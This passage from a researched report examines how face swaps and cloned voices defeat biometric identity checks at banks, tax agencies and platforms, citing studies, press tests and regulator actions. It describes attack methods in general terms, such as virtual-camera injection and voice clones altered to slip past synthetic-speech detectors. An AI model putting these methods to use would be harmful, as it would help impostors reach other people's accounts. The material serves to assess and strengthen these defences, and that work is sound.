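| Security of the whole service | Not assessed | Not assessed |

A product that passes only the European test may therefore still accept a good mask. The fourth row matters to buyers who rely on secure cameras, because they need separate evidence that the protected hardware works.

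Tests also go out of date, as a small experiment in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36 sessions, and in the other 72 they used one of two public face-swap programs to appear as someone else, sending the false video through a virtual camera. The system asked for gestures in random order, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face with a hand. It accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rejection rate for genuine sessions could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The researchers also left out sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were, so people who struggled with the gestures may be missing from the results.

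They then measured how well a detector separated fakes from real faces during each kind of gesture. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.878 when the volunteers sat still to 0.988 when the detector averaged over all the gestures. But when volunteers covered part of the face, the AUC for one of the two programs fell from 0.910 to 0.840. The researchers had switched on a feature in that program that leaves a hand in front of the false face intact. They did not repeat the test with it off, so they can't be sure it caused the drop. An earlier study had found that asking people to cover part of the face was effective against the face swaps of 2022.

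The two face-swap programs also took longer to satisfy the system, typically 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for a genuine user. The delay includes the time the attacker's computer needs to draw the face, so a faster computer would shorten it. A bank that set a time limit would have to allow for customers who have slow phones or trouble turning their heads.

### ID.me and the American tax service

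The best-known setback for compulsory face scans happened in the United States and had little to do with fakes. ID.me grew quickly during the pandemic because state agencies needed a way to stop people from claiming unemployment benefits in other people's names. At least 25 of these agencies hired the company and paid it nearly $45 million, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence* (2022), published by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. It presents the findings of two congressional committees, both chaired by Democrats.

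In June 2021 ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, said that America had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent claims, perhaps half of all the unemployment money. The committees repeatedly asked for the method behind this estimate but did not receive it. The Labor Department's inspector general had identified $45.7 billion in potential fraud, about a ninth as much. ID.me referred the committees to several other estimates, but these were lower and had appeared after Hall's statement. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, had cited ID.me's $400 billion in one of them, an estimate of $357 billion.

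Journal of Accountancy's *Congressional report criticizes contractor* reported that Hall denied exaggerating for commercial gain. In The Independent's *IRS contractor gets more scrutiny in congressional report*, a spokesman said it was premature to call the estimate baseless and pointed to officials in five states who credited the company with helping to prevent billions in fraud. He had a point, because the inspector general's lower figure of $45.7 billion counted only claims with particular warning signs. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated unemployment fraud during the pandemic at $100 billion to $135 billion. By that estimate, Hall's number was three or four times too high, and the inspector general's was less than half the probable total.

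The fraud estimate came from the company selling the check, and a higher estimate made the check seem more valuable to buyers. An agency that believed half its payments were going to thieves would accept a good deal of inconvenience to honest claimants.

ID.me told the committees that 10 to 15% of users could not verify themselves through the automated face match and had to prove their identity to an employee by video call. Some of these users may have been impostors, but the company did not provide a breakdown. More than 22 million Americans lost their jobs, and ID.me served roughly half the country. If half of those people had applied through ID.me, over a million would have needed a video call. The committees gave a more cautious estimate of potentially hundreds of thousands.

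In April 2021, the average wait for a video call exceeded four hours in 14 of the 21 states with data, and was nearly ten hours in North Dakota. Claimants could not book a time because the company had removed appointments after deciding that they were "hindering efficiency". People without a computer or smartphone had to wait on a borrowed device or in a public library. The average wait in New Jersey was only six minutes. The state had also hired a company that checked identities in person, which reduced demand for video calls.

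A small error in the forecast can produce a long queue. Suppose 10,000 people apply each day and the company hires enough staff for 1,000 calls a day, because it expects 10% to fail the automated check. If 15% fail, 1,500 people need a call and the queue grows by 500 a day. After four days, a new caller has 2,000 people ahead of them, or two days of work.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, was meanwhile considering ID.me for its own services. At a meeting in April 2021, the company told IRS officials that waits were "about 2 hours as of today". CyberScoop also noted that the average was more than twice that in most of the states ID.me served. The IRS later used ID.me for advance payments of a tax credit for parents. It then planned to require a face scan to use its online accounts from the summer of 2022.

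The plan provoked what Gizmodo called a major privacy backlash. Campaigners and members of Congress from both parties objected to a private company collecting taxpayers' face scans, and to a system that would shut out people who could not complete the scan. *ID.me Lied to the IRS About Wait Times*, by EPIC, a privacy group that led a coalition against the service, lists intrusive scans, long waits and misleading statements to the public. In February 2022 the IRS announced it would move away from face recognition by an outside company.

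The IRS did not remove ID.me, however. Two weeks after the announcement, it said that new users could verify themselves in a live video interview instead of a face scan, and taxpayers were still signing in through the company in later years. By the definitions used here, the IRS patched the control by making the face scan optional. The decision had little to do with whether ID.me's match could tell a real face from a fake one.

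The IRS responded much faster than the state agencies. Unemployed people had waited for hours in the spring of 2021, and most of those states kept using the service. The tax plan would have affected far more people, including people with time to write to Congress, and the IRS backed down within weeks of the outcry. It also had an alternative, since taxpayers could still file without an online account.

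### Checks that the law requires

Thailand and Vietnam made face scans compulsory for larger transfers to stop fraud, because a thief who had tricked a customer out of a password would then also have to pass the scan. Thailand's central bank has required a scan for mobile transfers of 50,000 baht (about $1,400) or more since 2023, and Vietnam's has required one for transfers above 10 million dong (about $400) since July 2024.

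Thieves therefore began to collect videos of people's faces. In February 2024 the security company Group-IB described a malicious phone app, disguised as a Thai government service, that asked victims to film themselves and photograph their identity cards. Thieves could use the footage to make face swaps. The request seemed plausible partly because Thai customers were by then used to being asked for face scans.

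Both countries kept their rules, and Vietnam added requirements. Since March 2026, its banking apps have had to shut down on phones that show signs of tampering, such as removal of the manufacturer's protections. This directly targets injection, because a phone that can replace its own camera picture has usually been altered in that way. It also locks out hobbyists who alter their phones for harmless reasons.

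A bank that chooses a face check freely compares the saving with its share of the fraud, but a bank under a mandate keeps the check as long as the penalty for dropping it exceeds the cost of running it. Fraud losses then affect only how much the bank spends on improvements beyond the legal minimum, so a rule that requires only "a face scan" can keep a useless scan in operation indefinitely. The regulator could repeal the rule, but it would then have to explain what should protect customers instead, and a scan that stops unskilled thieves is still better than none.

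### A video-game character passes for an adult

The same pressure exists where no money is at stake. Britain's Online Safety Act requires some platforms to use "robust" age checks to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, was testing face scans by April 2025, and users could upload an identity document instead. In Big Brother Watch's *Online social platform Discord is testing facial scanning tech to verify age* (2025), the privacy campaigner Madeleine Stone warned that many such methods were ineffective and exposed children and adults to security breaches and exclusion.

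An age check of this kind is less demanding than an identity check. The software estimates the age of the face in front of the camera and compares the estimate with a limit. It has no document portrait to match, so an impostor does not have to resemble anyone in particular. Nearly any middle-aged face will pass, whereas an identity check set to a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 rejects almost every stranger's face. The age check therefore relies entirely on liveness detection to keep out pictures.

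The duty took effect on July 25, 2025. That day a Discord user posted screenshots in which the check had apparently accepted Sam Porter Bridges, the hero of the video game *Death Stranding*, according to PinkNews' *Users claim Discord's age verification test can be tricked* (2025). The character has the face of the actor Norman Reedus, who was in his fifties. Discord's check asked users to open and close their mouths, and the game lets players change the character's expression. TechRadar's *Gamers are getting around Discord's new UK age verification tools* gave a similar account. The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2* reported that the character also passed Reddit's check. Discord's supplier was k-ID and Reddit's was Persona, so two separate products had the same weakness.

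These reports show that the trick worked for several people, but not how often it failed, since few users post screenshots of rejections. Its success is still surprising, because a face on a screen is one of the oldest presentation attacks and the standard test for liveness detection covers it. Either the products had weak defences or their operators had set them leniently.

Platforms have reasons to make their age checks lenient. An adult who is wrongly rejected complains or leaves, but a fifteen-year-old who is wrongly admitted has no reason to report it. When a bank's check admits an impostor, the real customer eventually notices the missing money. An age check has no such victim, so the platform may hear about an underage user only from a parent or a newspaper. The regulator is therefore almost the only party with both the power and a reason to demand a stricter setting.

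Ofcom, the British regulator, continued to enforce the duty despite the embarrassment. In December 2025 it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for lacking adequate age checks. Platforms following the news would have seen that they could be fined for having no check and ridiculed for having a weak one.

Discord went further than British law required. In early 2026 it announced that from March it would place users in a restricted "teen-appropriate experience" unless it had reason to think they were adults. As the digital rights group EFF explains in *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*, the company planned to identify most adults automatically from their account age, device and activity patterns. Only users whom the system classified as under 18, or could not classify, would have to scan their face or upload an identity document.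 After users objected, Discord postponed the worldwide launch to the second half of the year.

The new design would patch the old one indirectly. Fewer people would need a face scan, and a borrowed face would not change an account's history. But anyone sent to the scan could still try to fool it, so the scan would also need better liveness detection. The automatic sorting would make mistakes too, for example about an adult who has just joined. Uploading a document avoids the video-game problem, but somebody then has to store or at least handle a large number of passports. The breach in EFF's title had exposed images of users' identity documents through an outside supplier.

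### Hong Kong tests a patch

Banks in Hong Kong are now trying to detect false faces with more AI. In April 2025 the city's banking regulator, the HKMA, announced a workshop on deepfakes as part of its "GenA.I. Sandbox", where banks test new systems under supervision before offering them to customers (HKMA, 2025). In October it chose 27 projects from 20 banks, out of more than 60 proposals.

One of the banks was Ping An Digital Bank, whose system examines customers' selfies as they verify their identity and flags faces that seem forged or manipulated. In a press release on October 15, 2026, the bank announced that the tests had shown "a detection accuracy of over 96%" (LiveNews.co.nz, *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA's Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort*, 2026). The figure comes from the bank's chief executive, Ronald Iu, not the regulator. *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA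 sandbox* (Liang, 2026) also attributes it to the bank.

The bank also has a stake in the product. It built the system with OneConnect, a technology company in the Ping An group. Qianlong's *金融壹账通携手平安数字银行完成香港金管局GenA.I.沙盒测试* (2026), which carries OneConnect's account, describes the project as cooperation within that group. OneConnect advertises a detection rate of over 99% for its product. HSBC tested deepfake detection in the same programme and called the trial a success, but Now Finance's *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例* gives no accuracy figure for it.

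A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error. Suppose a test has 500 real faces and 500 fakes. A detector is 96% accurate if it accepts every real face but misses 40 fakes (8%), and also if it catches every fake but rejects 40 real customers (8%). The announcement does not give the two error rates separately or name the face-swap programs the bank used. Firc and colleagues found that the choice of program makes a large difference.

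Fakes are also far rarer in real use than in most tests. OneConnect says that financial institutions in mainland China have used its technology more than 90 million times and that it has blocked over 20,000 attacks, or about one in every 4,500 checks. If attacks were that common in Hong Kong, and the detector caught 96% of them while wrongly flagging 4% of genuine customers, only about one flag in 190 would be correct. If it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1%, one in 46 would be correct. The count leaves out attacks that the product missed, so the real proportion of fakes may be higher. Even so, as with a fraud screen, a bank should not refuse people on a flag alone. It would do better to ask them for something that does not depend on the same video, such as visiting a branch or scanning the chip in their identity card.

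OneConnect has agreements with two local banks, and it expects the resulting systems to cover more than 70% of the city's retail banking customers. A face swap that fooled this one product could then work against most of those customers.

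## Cloned voices against bank and government phone lines, 2023 to 2024

HSBC assured its customers in May 2021 that fraudsters "can't replicate someone's voice". Six months later, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues showed in *Hello, It's Me* (2021) that free software could copy a voice from less than five minutes of recorded speech. An attacker still had to find the right research code and get it running, but by early 2023 anyone could upload a recording to a website and type the words they wanted the cloned voice to say. Reporters began using cloned voices to call their own banks.

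### Azure, WeChat and Alexa

HSBC's claim was once more reasonable than it sounds now. Wenger and colleagues first repeated a 2015 attack, whose synthetic speech still fooled a verifier from that period more than 90% of the time. But Microsoft's newer Azure service accepted only 11% of one attacker's fakes and 2% of another's, and Resemblyzer, a modern open-source verifier, accepted none. A bank that bought an up-to-date system in the late 2010s had some reason to think the problem was shrinking. The problem returned when developers began using deep learning for speech synthesis, as they already had for verification.

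The researchers then used two newer programs to clone the voices of 90 speakers from public collections of recordings, and tried ten phrases per speaker. One program mostly failed. Resemblyzer accepted 50% of the other program's fakes of native English speakers from one collection and 100% from a second, probably because the developers of that program and of Resemblyzer used the same training method. Azure accepted 30% and 22%, respectively.

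The success rate varied widely between people. Azure accepted at least one of the ten fakes for 25 of the 40 native speakers. If every fake had had the same 25.5% chance, the number would have been about 38, since 1 − 0.745¹⁰ is 95%, so some voices were easier to copy than others. In one collection, Azure accepted 47% of the fakes of women and 8% of those of men. When the researchers added noise to the recordings before cloning, neither verifier accepted any fakes.

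Fourteen volunteers played clones of their own voices through a loudspeaker to their own phones. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, lets users log in by reading out an eight-digit number and allows six voice attempts a day. Nine volunteers got into their WeChat accounts with the clones. For eight of the nine, only one or two of their six fakes worked reliably, so a limit of two or three attempts would probably have kept some of them out. Amazon's assistant Alexa accepted at least two cloned commands from every volunteer, some of which gave access to private email.

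### Detectors against altered clones

Companies that sell voice verification responded with detectors, which look for traces of synthetic speech. In 2023 two computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, tested these detectors as part of a stricter system than the fixed sentence at HSBC or Lloyds. Their caller has to repeat a random phrase, and gets in only if

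(voice matches the voiceprint) and (detector judges the speech human) and (words match the phrase)

The researchers combined 14 detectors with five verifiers, including one that Amazon sells to call centres. They tried 474 clones, first unchanged and then after a program had removed some of the traces that detectors rely on. The table gives the chance of getting past Amazon's verifier, one of four detectors and the phrase check within six tries.

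| Detector | Ordinary clones | Altered clones |
|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| WAV2VEC | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| AASIST | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| SSNET | 8.7% | 95.5% |

Across all 70 combinations, the chance was between 0% and 22% for ordinary clones and between 10% and 99% for altered ones. The results for ordinary clones are encouraging for banks, because Amazon's verifier alone accepted 69% of them at the first attempt, and any of these detectors would have greatly reduced that share. Amazon added a detector after the researchers reported their findings. However, the clones came from a 2019 research collection, and newer ones may leave fewer traces.

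Kassis and Hengartner calculated the figures for six tries from how often a single fake would pass, which they measured, and assumed that the tries were independent. The Azure results suggest that they often aren't, because after five fakes of a voice have failed, that voice is probably one of the harder ones to fake. Kassis and Hengartner defend the assumption by arguing that an attacker can switch between many cloning programs and recordings.

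Phone lines made things harder for both attackers and defenders. Only eight of the 14 detectors worked over a phone line at all. The best missed 1.5% of ordinary clones and 6% of altered ones per attempt, while the other seven missed 8 to 14% of ordinary clones and 22 to 57% of altered ones. The "up to 99 per cent" figure in the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* therefore describes the weakest systems under the best conditions for the attacker. The university reported a success rate against Amazon's service of 10% for one attempt and over 40% within half a minute.

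### Lloyds, Centrelink and Chase

In February 2023 the technology reporter Joseph Cox called Lloyds Bank's automated line and used an AI clone of his own voice, played from his laptop, to get into his account. For Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023), he had recorded about five minutes of himself reading from European data protection law and uploaded it for free to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Most of the services he tried had trouble with his British accent. The bank asked for his date of birth, which he typed in, and then for the sentence "my voice is my password". Its system rejected the clone several times but accepted it after Cox made the speech sound more natural. He could then see his balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

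Lloyds replied that Voice ID was optional and offered "higher levels of security than traditional knowledge-based authentication methods", meaning passwords, PINs and security questions. It said its layered approach gave customers the right level of protection. The bank said it knew about synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures, but had not seen a case of a criminal using one to defraud its customers, and that fraudsters found other methods more attractive.

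A month later, a Guardian Australia journalist got into their own Centrelink account using their customer reference number and a clone of their voice made from four minutes of audio. Callers to Centrelink's phone line can hear about their benefit payments and order documents by post, including replacement concession cards. According to the newspaper's *AI can fool voice recognition used to verify identity by Centrelink*, 3.8 million Centrelink clients used a voiceprint, and more than 7.1 million people had verified their voice with the tax office.

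Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, had assured customers on its website that the system could recognise impostors and recorded voices. One successful fake is enough to show that this is not always true. The agency still called voice ID "highly secure". It would not tell the newspaper whether it planned to change or remove the check, but said it scanned for threats and ran extra checks when it noticed something unusual. The tax office said it had robust measures against threats, including voice cloning.

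Nuance, which supplied the technology, referred the newspaper to a blog post in which it claimed that its latest products could detect 86% to 99% of cloned voices, depending on the product. At the lower figure, a caller with three different clones would get at least one past the detector 36% of the time, assuming each attempt was independent. Nuance's figures also covered only its latest products, and an agency that enrolled its first callers in 2009 would not automatically have one of those installed.

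In April, Stern (2023) repeated the experiment for the Wall Street Journal in *I Cloned Myself With AI. She Fooled My Bank and My Family*. According to the newsletter FutureParty, her bank was Chase, and the clone got as far as a human representative.

### Questions from the Senate and advice from OpenAI

A May 4 letter to TD Bank from the US Senate Banking Committee (2023) cites all three of these tests and the twin who had fooled HSBC. The committee's chairman, Sherrod Brown, also wrote to JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Charles Schwab, according to Vice's *Senator Asks Big Banks How They're Going to Stop AI Cloned Voices*. He complained that banks promoted voice checks as safe without telling customers about the risks.

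Brown asked what a caller could see after passing the check, how often the bank reassessed it, what the bank was doing about AI, and how it responded to breaches. Many of his other questions concerned the privacy of customers' recordings. He did not ask how many impostors had passed the check, or what share of cloned voices the system had accepted in the bank's own tests. Without those figures, even complete answers could not have shown how safe the checks were.

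The banks had two weeks to reply. In July, Brown and three other members of the Senate Banking Committee told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, that the banks did not have a "uniform and robust approach" to threats from AI, and asked the bureau to act. The senators did not quote the replies, and no bank appears to have published its own. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six banks had poor defences or only one or two did.

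The next warning came from OpenAI on March 29, 2024. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* introduced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, and recommended "phasing out voice based authentication as a security measure for accessing bank accounts". OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022 but had let only a small group of partners use it because of the potential for misuse.

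This advice was sound, and OpenAI knew how good the clones were, but banks would have to pay for a replacement. OpenAI still saw a use for voice checks. In the same post, it proposed that cloning services use them to verify that the original speaker had knowingly agreed to the cloning.

ValidSoft's *Real Human?* (2024) called the idea of abandoning voice checks "misguided and incorrect", though ValidSoft sells voice security and so has a commercial interest in the question. Pindrop, which also has a commercial interest in the threat, had reported two weeks before OpenAI's post that fraudsters were already using synthetic voices to get past automated phone checks. CX Today's *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication* adds that some fraudsters had changed customers' home and email addresses this way, which could let them intercept one-time passwords or new credit cards.

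### The same answer 21 months later

In November 2024 the BBC reporter Shari Vahl phoned Santander and Halifax and played a clone of her voice that an expert had made from one of her radio interviews. She recounts in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that both banks' systems accepted it. She had used studio loudspeakers, so she tried again at her kitchen table with an ordinary iPad, and that worked too.

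Halifax belongs to the same group as Lloyds, and its reply to Vahl was almost word for word what Lloyds had told Cox in February 2023. Santander said it had seen no fraud as a result of voice ID, which it called one element of its security, and that it constantly reviewed and improved its systems. The table shows which arguments each institution used when a reporter told it about a successful clone.

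| | No fraud seen | Other checks as well | Better than passwords and questions | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Services Australia, March 2023 | No | In unusual cases | No | No |
| Santander, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halifax, November 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The voice check is optional, so customers who distrust it can decline, and a politician or radio presenter would be wise to do so. But the option to decline is little evidence that the check is secure, and customers can only make that choice if they know the risk. When Cox made his call, Lloyds was still telling customers that their voice was like a fingerprint.

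### What the caller needed besides the voice

None of these callers got in with a voice alone. Cox needed a date of birth, and the Guardian's journalist needed a customer number. Vahl was calling from the phone number she had registered with her bank, and Santander's automated greeting mentioned it.

How much an extra requirement helps depends on who already has the information. Many websites and data brokers hold people's dates of birth, and criminals can often get them from leaked records. A gang that works from such records will choose victims whose date of birth it knows, so asking for it stops hardly any of the gang's attempts. Centrelink printed the customer number on its letters, and childcare centres used it too. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* tells customers that they won't need a PIN or have to answer security questions once they have a voiceprint, so on that line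 the voice replaced those checks.

The registered phone is a better safeguard than the voice check. Vahl thought a criminal would have to steal her phone and keep it unlocked, which she called "not straightforward, but very possible". Fraudsters can sometimes falsify the number that a call appears to come from, and neither bank told her whether its system would detect this. Both safeguards can also fail together, since a stolen, unlocked phone may well contain videos of the owner talking, which the thief could use to clone the owner's voice.

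The banks had further checks for riskier requests, according to Santander, and none of the reporters tried to move money to a stranger. So the tests don't contradict the claim that voice ID is one layer among several. They do show that the checks protecting a customer's balance and transactions were weak. A woman had recently told Vahl's radio programme that a fraudster had used his knowledge of her transactions to convince her he was calling from her bank. An impostor who only hears a list of recent payments can use it to deceive a customer in the same way.

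Guardian Australia suggested that the tax office was less exposed than Centrelink because its callers spoke to staff, so anyone using a cloned voice would have to answer quickly and well. This is plausible, but agents may not notice a strange voice. Wenger and colleagues held video interviews, with the cameras off, in which one of two interviewers spoke only through a cloned voice. All 14 participants, computer science students, complied with the requests made in that voice, including giving their student number. Ten had been told that this interviewer was ill. But the cloned voice was only used for three prepared questions, which is much easier than replying to a tax officer.

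### Testing one's own account

A reporter who attacks their own account has advantages that a thief lacks. Cox could record himself in a quiet room for as long as he liked, knew his own details, and could keep trying after several failures. The quality of the recordings mattered, since poor ones had made the attack useless in the Chicago experiments. Some reporters may also have had every clone rejected by their banks and never written about it, because failed tests make bad stories. These few successes prove that the attack was possible at four or five institutions, but not how often it would work on a random customer.

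The bank may also have checked more than the voice. Some phone lines assess the number, the device or the customer's habits in the background, and a reporter calling from their own phone would look normal on all of them. Services Australia may run the additional tests it promises in unusual circumstances, but the Guardian's experiment would not have triggered them. In a fairer trial, a consenting customer would give someone else their date of birth and a few public recordings, and that person would call from another phone.

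In other ways the reporters were weak attackers. Cox and Stern used a commercial service open to anyone, and none of the reporters tried hundreds of customers to find the few whose voices are easy to copy. An expert made Vahl's clone, but from a broadcast that anyone could have recorded. The amount of speech needed to clone a voice was also falling, from five minutes for Cox to 15 seconds for OpenAI's unreleased model.

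### Whether a bank would notice

British banks must refund nearly all unauthorised payments, so customers who lose money have a strong reason to complain. The banks would therefore have noticed if criminals had been using cloned voices to empty accounts on a large scale in 2023. This makes a claim to have seen no fraud more credible from Lloyds or Santander than from an agency whose clients might never learn of an intrusion.

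They might not have identified the cause. An investigator looking into a disputed payment could play back the call, but might not be able to tell a clone from the customer. In an online experiment, Kassis and Hengartner played pairs of recordings to 20 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. The listeners said "different" for 18% of genuine pairs, 30% of pairs that included an ordinary clone and 50% of pairs that included an altered one. An investigator who heard a different speaker would therefore learn little, because listeners gave that answer only 1.7 times as often for ordinary clones as for genuine pairs. More often, the investigator would conclude that the customer had made the call, leaving the customer in much the same position as the victims of phantom withdrawals in the 1980s. A bank's fraud team might do better, because the listeners did not know the speakers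 and had no special equipment.

Intrusions that take only information are even harder to count. If a fraudster learns a customer's recent payments through the voice line and then persuades her to transfer her savings, the bank will record the loss as a scam in which she authorised the payment. Santander could investigate that case thoroughly and still truthfully report no fraud "as a result of the use of voice ID". A record of no fraud also means little unless we know how many people have tried to fool the system.

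Criminals did use voice cloning for purposes other than defeating voice checks. Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for* describes evidence from National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, that an organised operation cloned older people's voices and used them to set up direct debits over the phone. These criminals evidently found synthetic voices attractive, contrary to what Lloyds had said about fraudsters in general.

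### Better than a security question

The best argument for the banks is that criminals could defeat passwords, the alternative to voice ID, in bulk. A gang that has bought 10,000 stolen passwords can try them all with little work per victim. To use clones, it would have to find customers who had enrolled in voice ID, get a clean recording of each one, match it to the right bank and personal details, and place the calls, after which it might see only a balance. Tricking customers into revealing their passwords was easier. Cox himself wrote that, while synthetic-voice fraud was rare, most customers were probably better off with voice ID, unless they were public figures. Kassis, too, considered a voice check better than no additional security, although he told IT Brew that he expected to hear of real attacks (*University of Waterloo team breaks voice authentication systems*, 2023).

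Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 20% of determined impostors can answer the security questions. Suppose also that the voice check accepts 69% of voice clones, as Amazon's verifier did without a detector, and rejects all other impostors. The voice check is then safer than the questions if fewer than 29% of impostors use a clone, because 69% of 29% is about 20%. In early 2023 the share using clones was probably far below 29%.

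A good detector strengthens the banks' case. If it catches 86% of clones, the low end of Nuance's claim, and its errors are independent of the verifier's, about 10% of clones get through on a single attempt. The voice check is then safer than the questions, even if every impostor has a clone. With three independent attempts, however, the figure rises to 26%, which makes the questions safer again. So "better than passwords" could be true for one bank and false for another, depending on its detector, its limit on attempts and the habits of local criminals. Lloyds, Halifax and Santander gave the reporters none of this information.

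The calculation also assumes that the voice check replaces the questions and doesn't just give impostors a second way in.

Security questions are a low standard for a bank. Rachel Tobac, who runs a company that tests firms' resistance to impostors, told Cox that organisations should switch as soon as possible to multi-factor authentication, which combines different kinds of evidence. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, the fraud adviser Jim Mortensen said, "We've known for a long time that voice ID is spoofable." Santander's phone line could already recognise a registered number. Asking the customer to approve the call in the bank's app would have used the same phone, and a recording of her voice would not have been enough to approve it.

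## Voice checks after their defeat, 2025 to 2026

On July 22, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. "That is a crazy thing to still be doing," he said. "AI has fully defeated that." According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections* (2025), he also expected a fraud crisis, with fake video calls following fake voice calls. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who was hosting the discussion, replied that this might be something to "think about partnering on".

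A week later, the bankers who spoke to American Banker wanted to add other checks alongside biometrics, such as a PIN or a deepfake detector, and were in no rush to drop their voice checks. One bank, Bankwell, was still evaluating biometric products. In the newspaper's survey of 125 executives that spring, a third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing for such attacks and 20% had no formal plan. The survey covered deepfakes of every kind, so it does not show how many of the attacks were on voice checks.

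### Three cloning programs against one verifier

In January 2026 Hong and colleagues, two of whom work at the Chinese online bank WeBank, published a test that helps to judge Altman's claim. They took recordings of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women, and used 20 minutes of speech from each speaker to train three free cloning programs. Each program then produced 20 minutes of fake speech per speaker. The researchers used no other attack on the verifier. They set its threshold to give a false acceptance rate of 0.01% and counted how many clones it accepted.

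| Cloning program | Clones accepted | Average match score |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

The verifier accepted clones from even the least successful program over 4,000 times as often as it would accept an ordinary stranger. "Fully defeated" is still a little strong, because the verifier rejected between 17% and 57% of the clones. But an attacker can choose the best program and usually call again.

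A stricter threshold would not have helped much. Hong and colleagues do not give the threshold, but it can be estimated from the table. GPT-SoVITS clones scored 0.598 on average, and slightly more than half passed. RVC clones averaged 0.558, and slightly fewer than half passed. If the scores spread evenly around their averages, the threshold was about 0.58. Raising it to 0.68 would have stopped about half of the Bert-VITS2 clones, but it would also have turned away many real customers, because two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

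The researchers call the verifier commercial in their abstract, but they trained it themselves, using a published design and a public collection of speech. They did not test any bank's system, and a bank's phone line might limit attempts or check the caller's number. Twenty minutes of speech is also far more than the five minutes Joseph Cox needed to fool Lloyds. The researchers list GPT-SoVITS as needing only 30 seconds to two minutes, but they did not test clones made from so little speech.

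### A detector meets clones it has not seen

Banks that want to keep voice recognition can add a detector for synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues trained one on clones from their three programs. Its equal error rate was 0.83%, meaning that when the detector is set so that both error rates are equal, it misses about 8 of every 1,000 clones and wrongly flags about 8 of every 1,000 genuine recordings.

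| Test | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| New speakers, cloned by the same three programs | 0.83% |
| Eight newer speech programs, absent from training | 24.84% |
| Two English collections from 2021 | 3.48% and 4.59% |
| Same three programs, with background noise | 16.24% |
| With background noise, after training on noisy speech | 2.55% |

The detector did well against clones from familiar programs but misjudged about a quarter of the recordings in a test using unfamiliar programs. That test was small, with 169 fakes and 157 real clips, so the true rate could easily be six points higher or lower. Many of the fakes came from programs that the public could try only as demonstrations. If developers picked their best clips for these demonstrations, the fakes in the test were harder to detect than those in an ordinary attack would be.

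A change of language reduced detectors' accuracy far less than a change of speech program did. Noise reduced it a lot at first, but training mostly fixed this. A developer can add noise to the training recordings in advance, but can't add clones from a program that nobody has released. Hong and colleagues write that new types of speech program appear every month, while retraining a detector takes months or years.

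A detector therefore protects less than its advertised accuracy suggests. Suppose an attacker's clones pass the verifier 82.7% of the time and the detector's mistakes are independent of the verifier's. If the detector was trained on output from the cloning program, about 0.7% of the clones get through. If it performs as it did on the eight new programs, about 20% get through, and an attacker with three independent tries succeeds about half the time.

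The bank would also wrongly flag a quarter of its real customers, which no call centre could tolerate. It would instead choose a threshold that flags perhaps 1% of them, and would then miss even more of the new clones. Once the threshold is fixed, a new cloning program does not change the number of real customers flagged. The daily figures look the same as before because the only change is that more clones pass unnoticed.

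A detector is therefore worth buying mainly from a supplier that will keep retraining it, and a buyer should ask how well it detects clones made by programs released after its last update. Nuance claimed in 2023 that its products could detect 86% to 99% of clones, but that figure did not show how well they would detect clones from newer programs.

### Still like a fingerprint

Reporters fooled the voice checks at Lloyds, Halifax, Santander and Services Australia in 2023 or 2024, but all four still offered them in 2026. In November Lloyds still assured customers that nobody else could use their voice to reach their account information. Its only warning about synthetic speech advised customers who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol, because some synthesisers have the same voice.

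Halifax had the same advice on its page in August. Callers to its automated line can hear their balance, transfer money, pay bills and order a replacement card or PIN. They can also change their security number, which the bank accepts as proof of identity when the voice check fails. Halifax may well ask for more evidence before allowing some of these, since it told Shari Vahl it had other checks, but it does not tell customers which ones. In July Santander's *Telephone Banking* page still advertised a service that "lets your voice be your password". Ulster Bank called voice the most secure way to protect an account "because nobody can copy your voiceprint".

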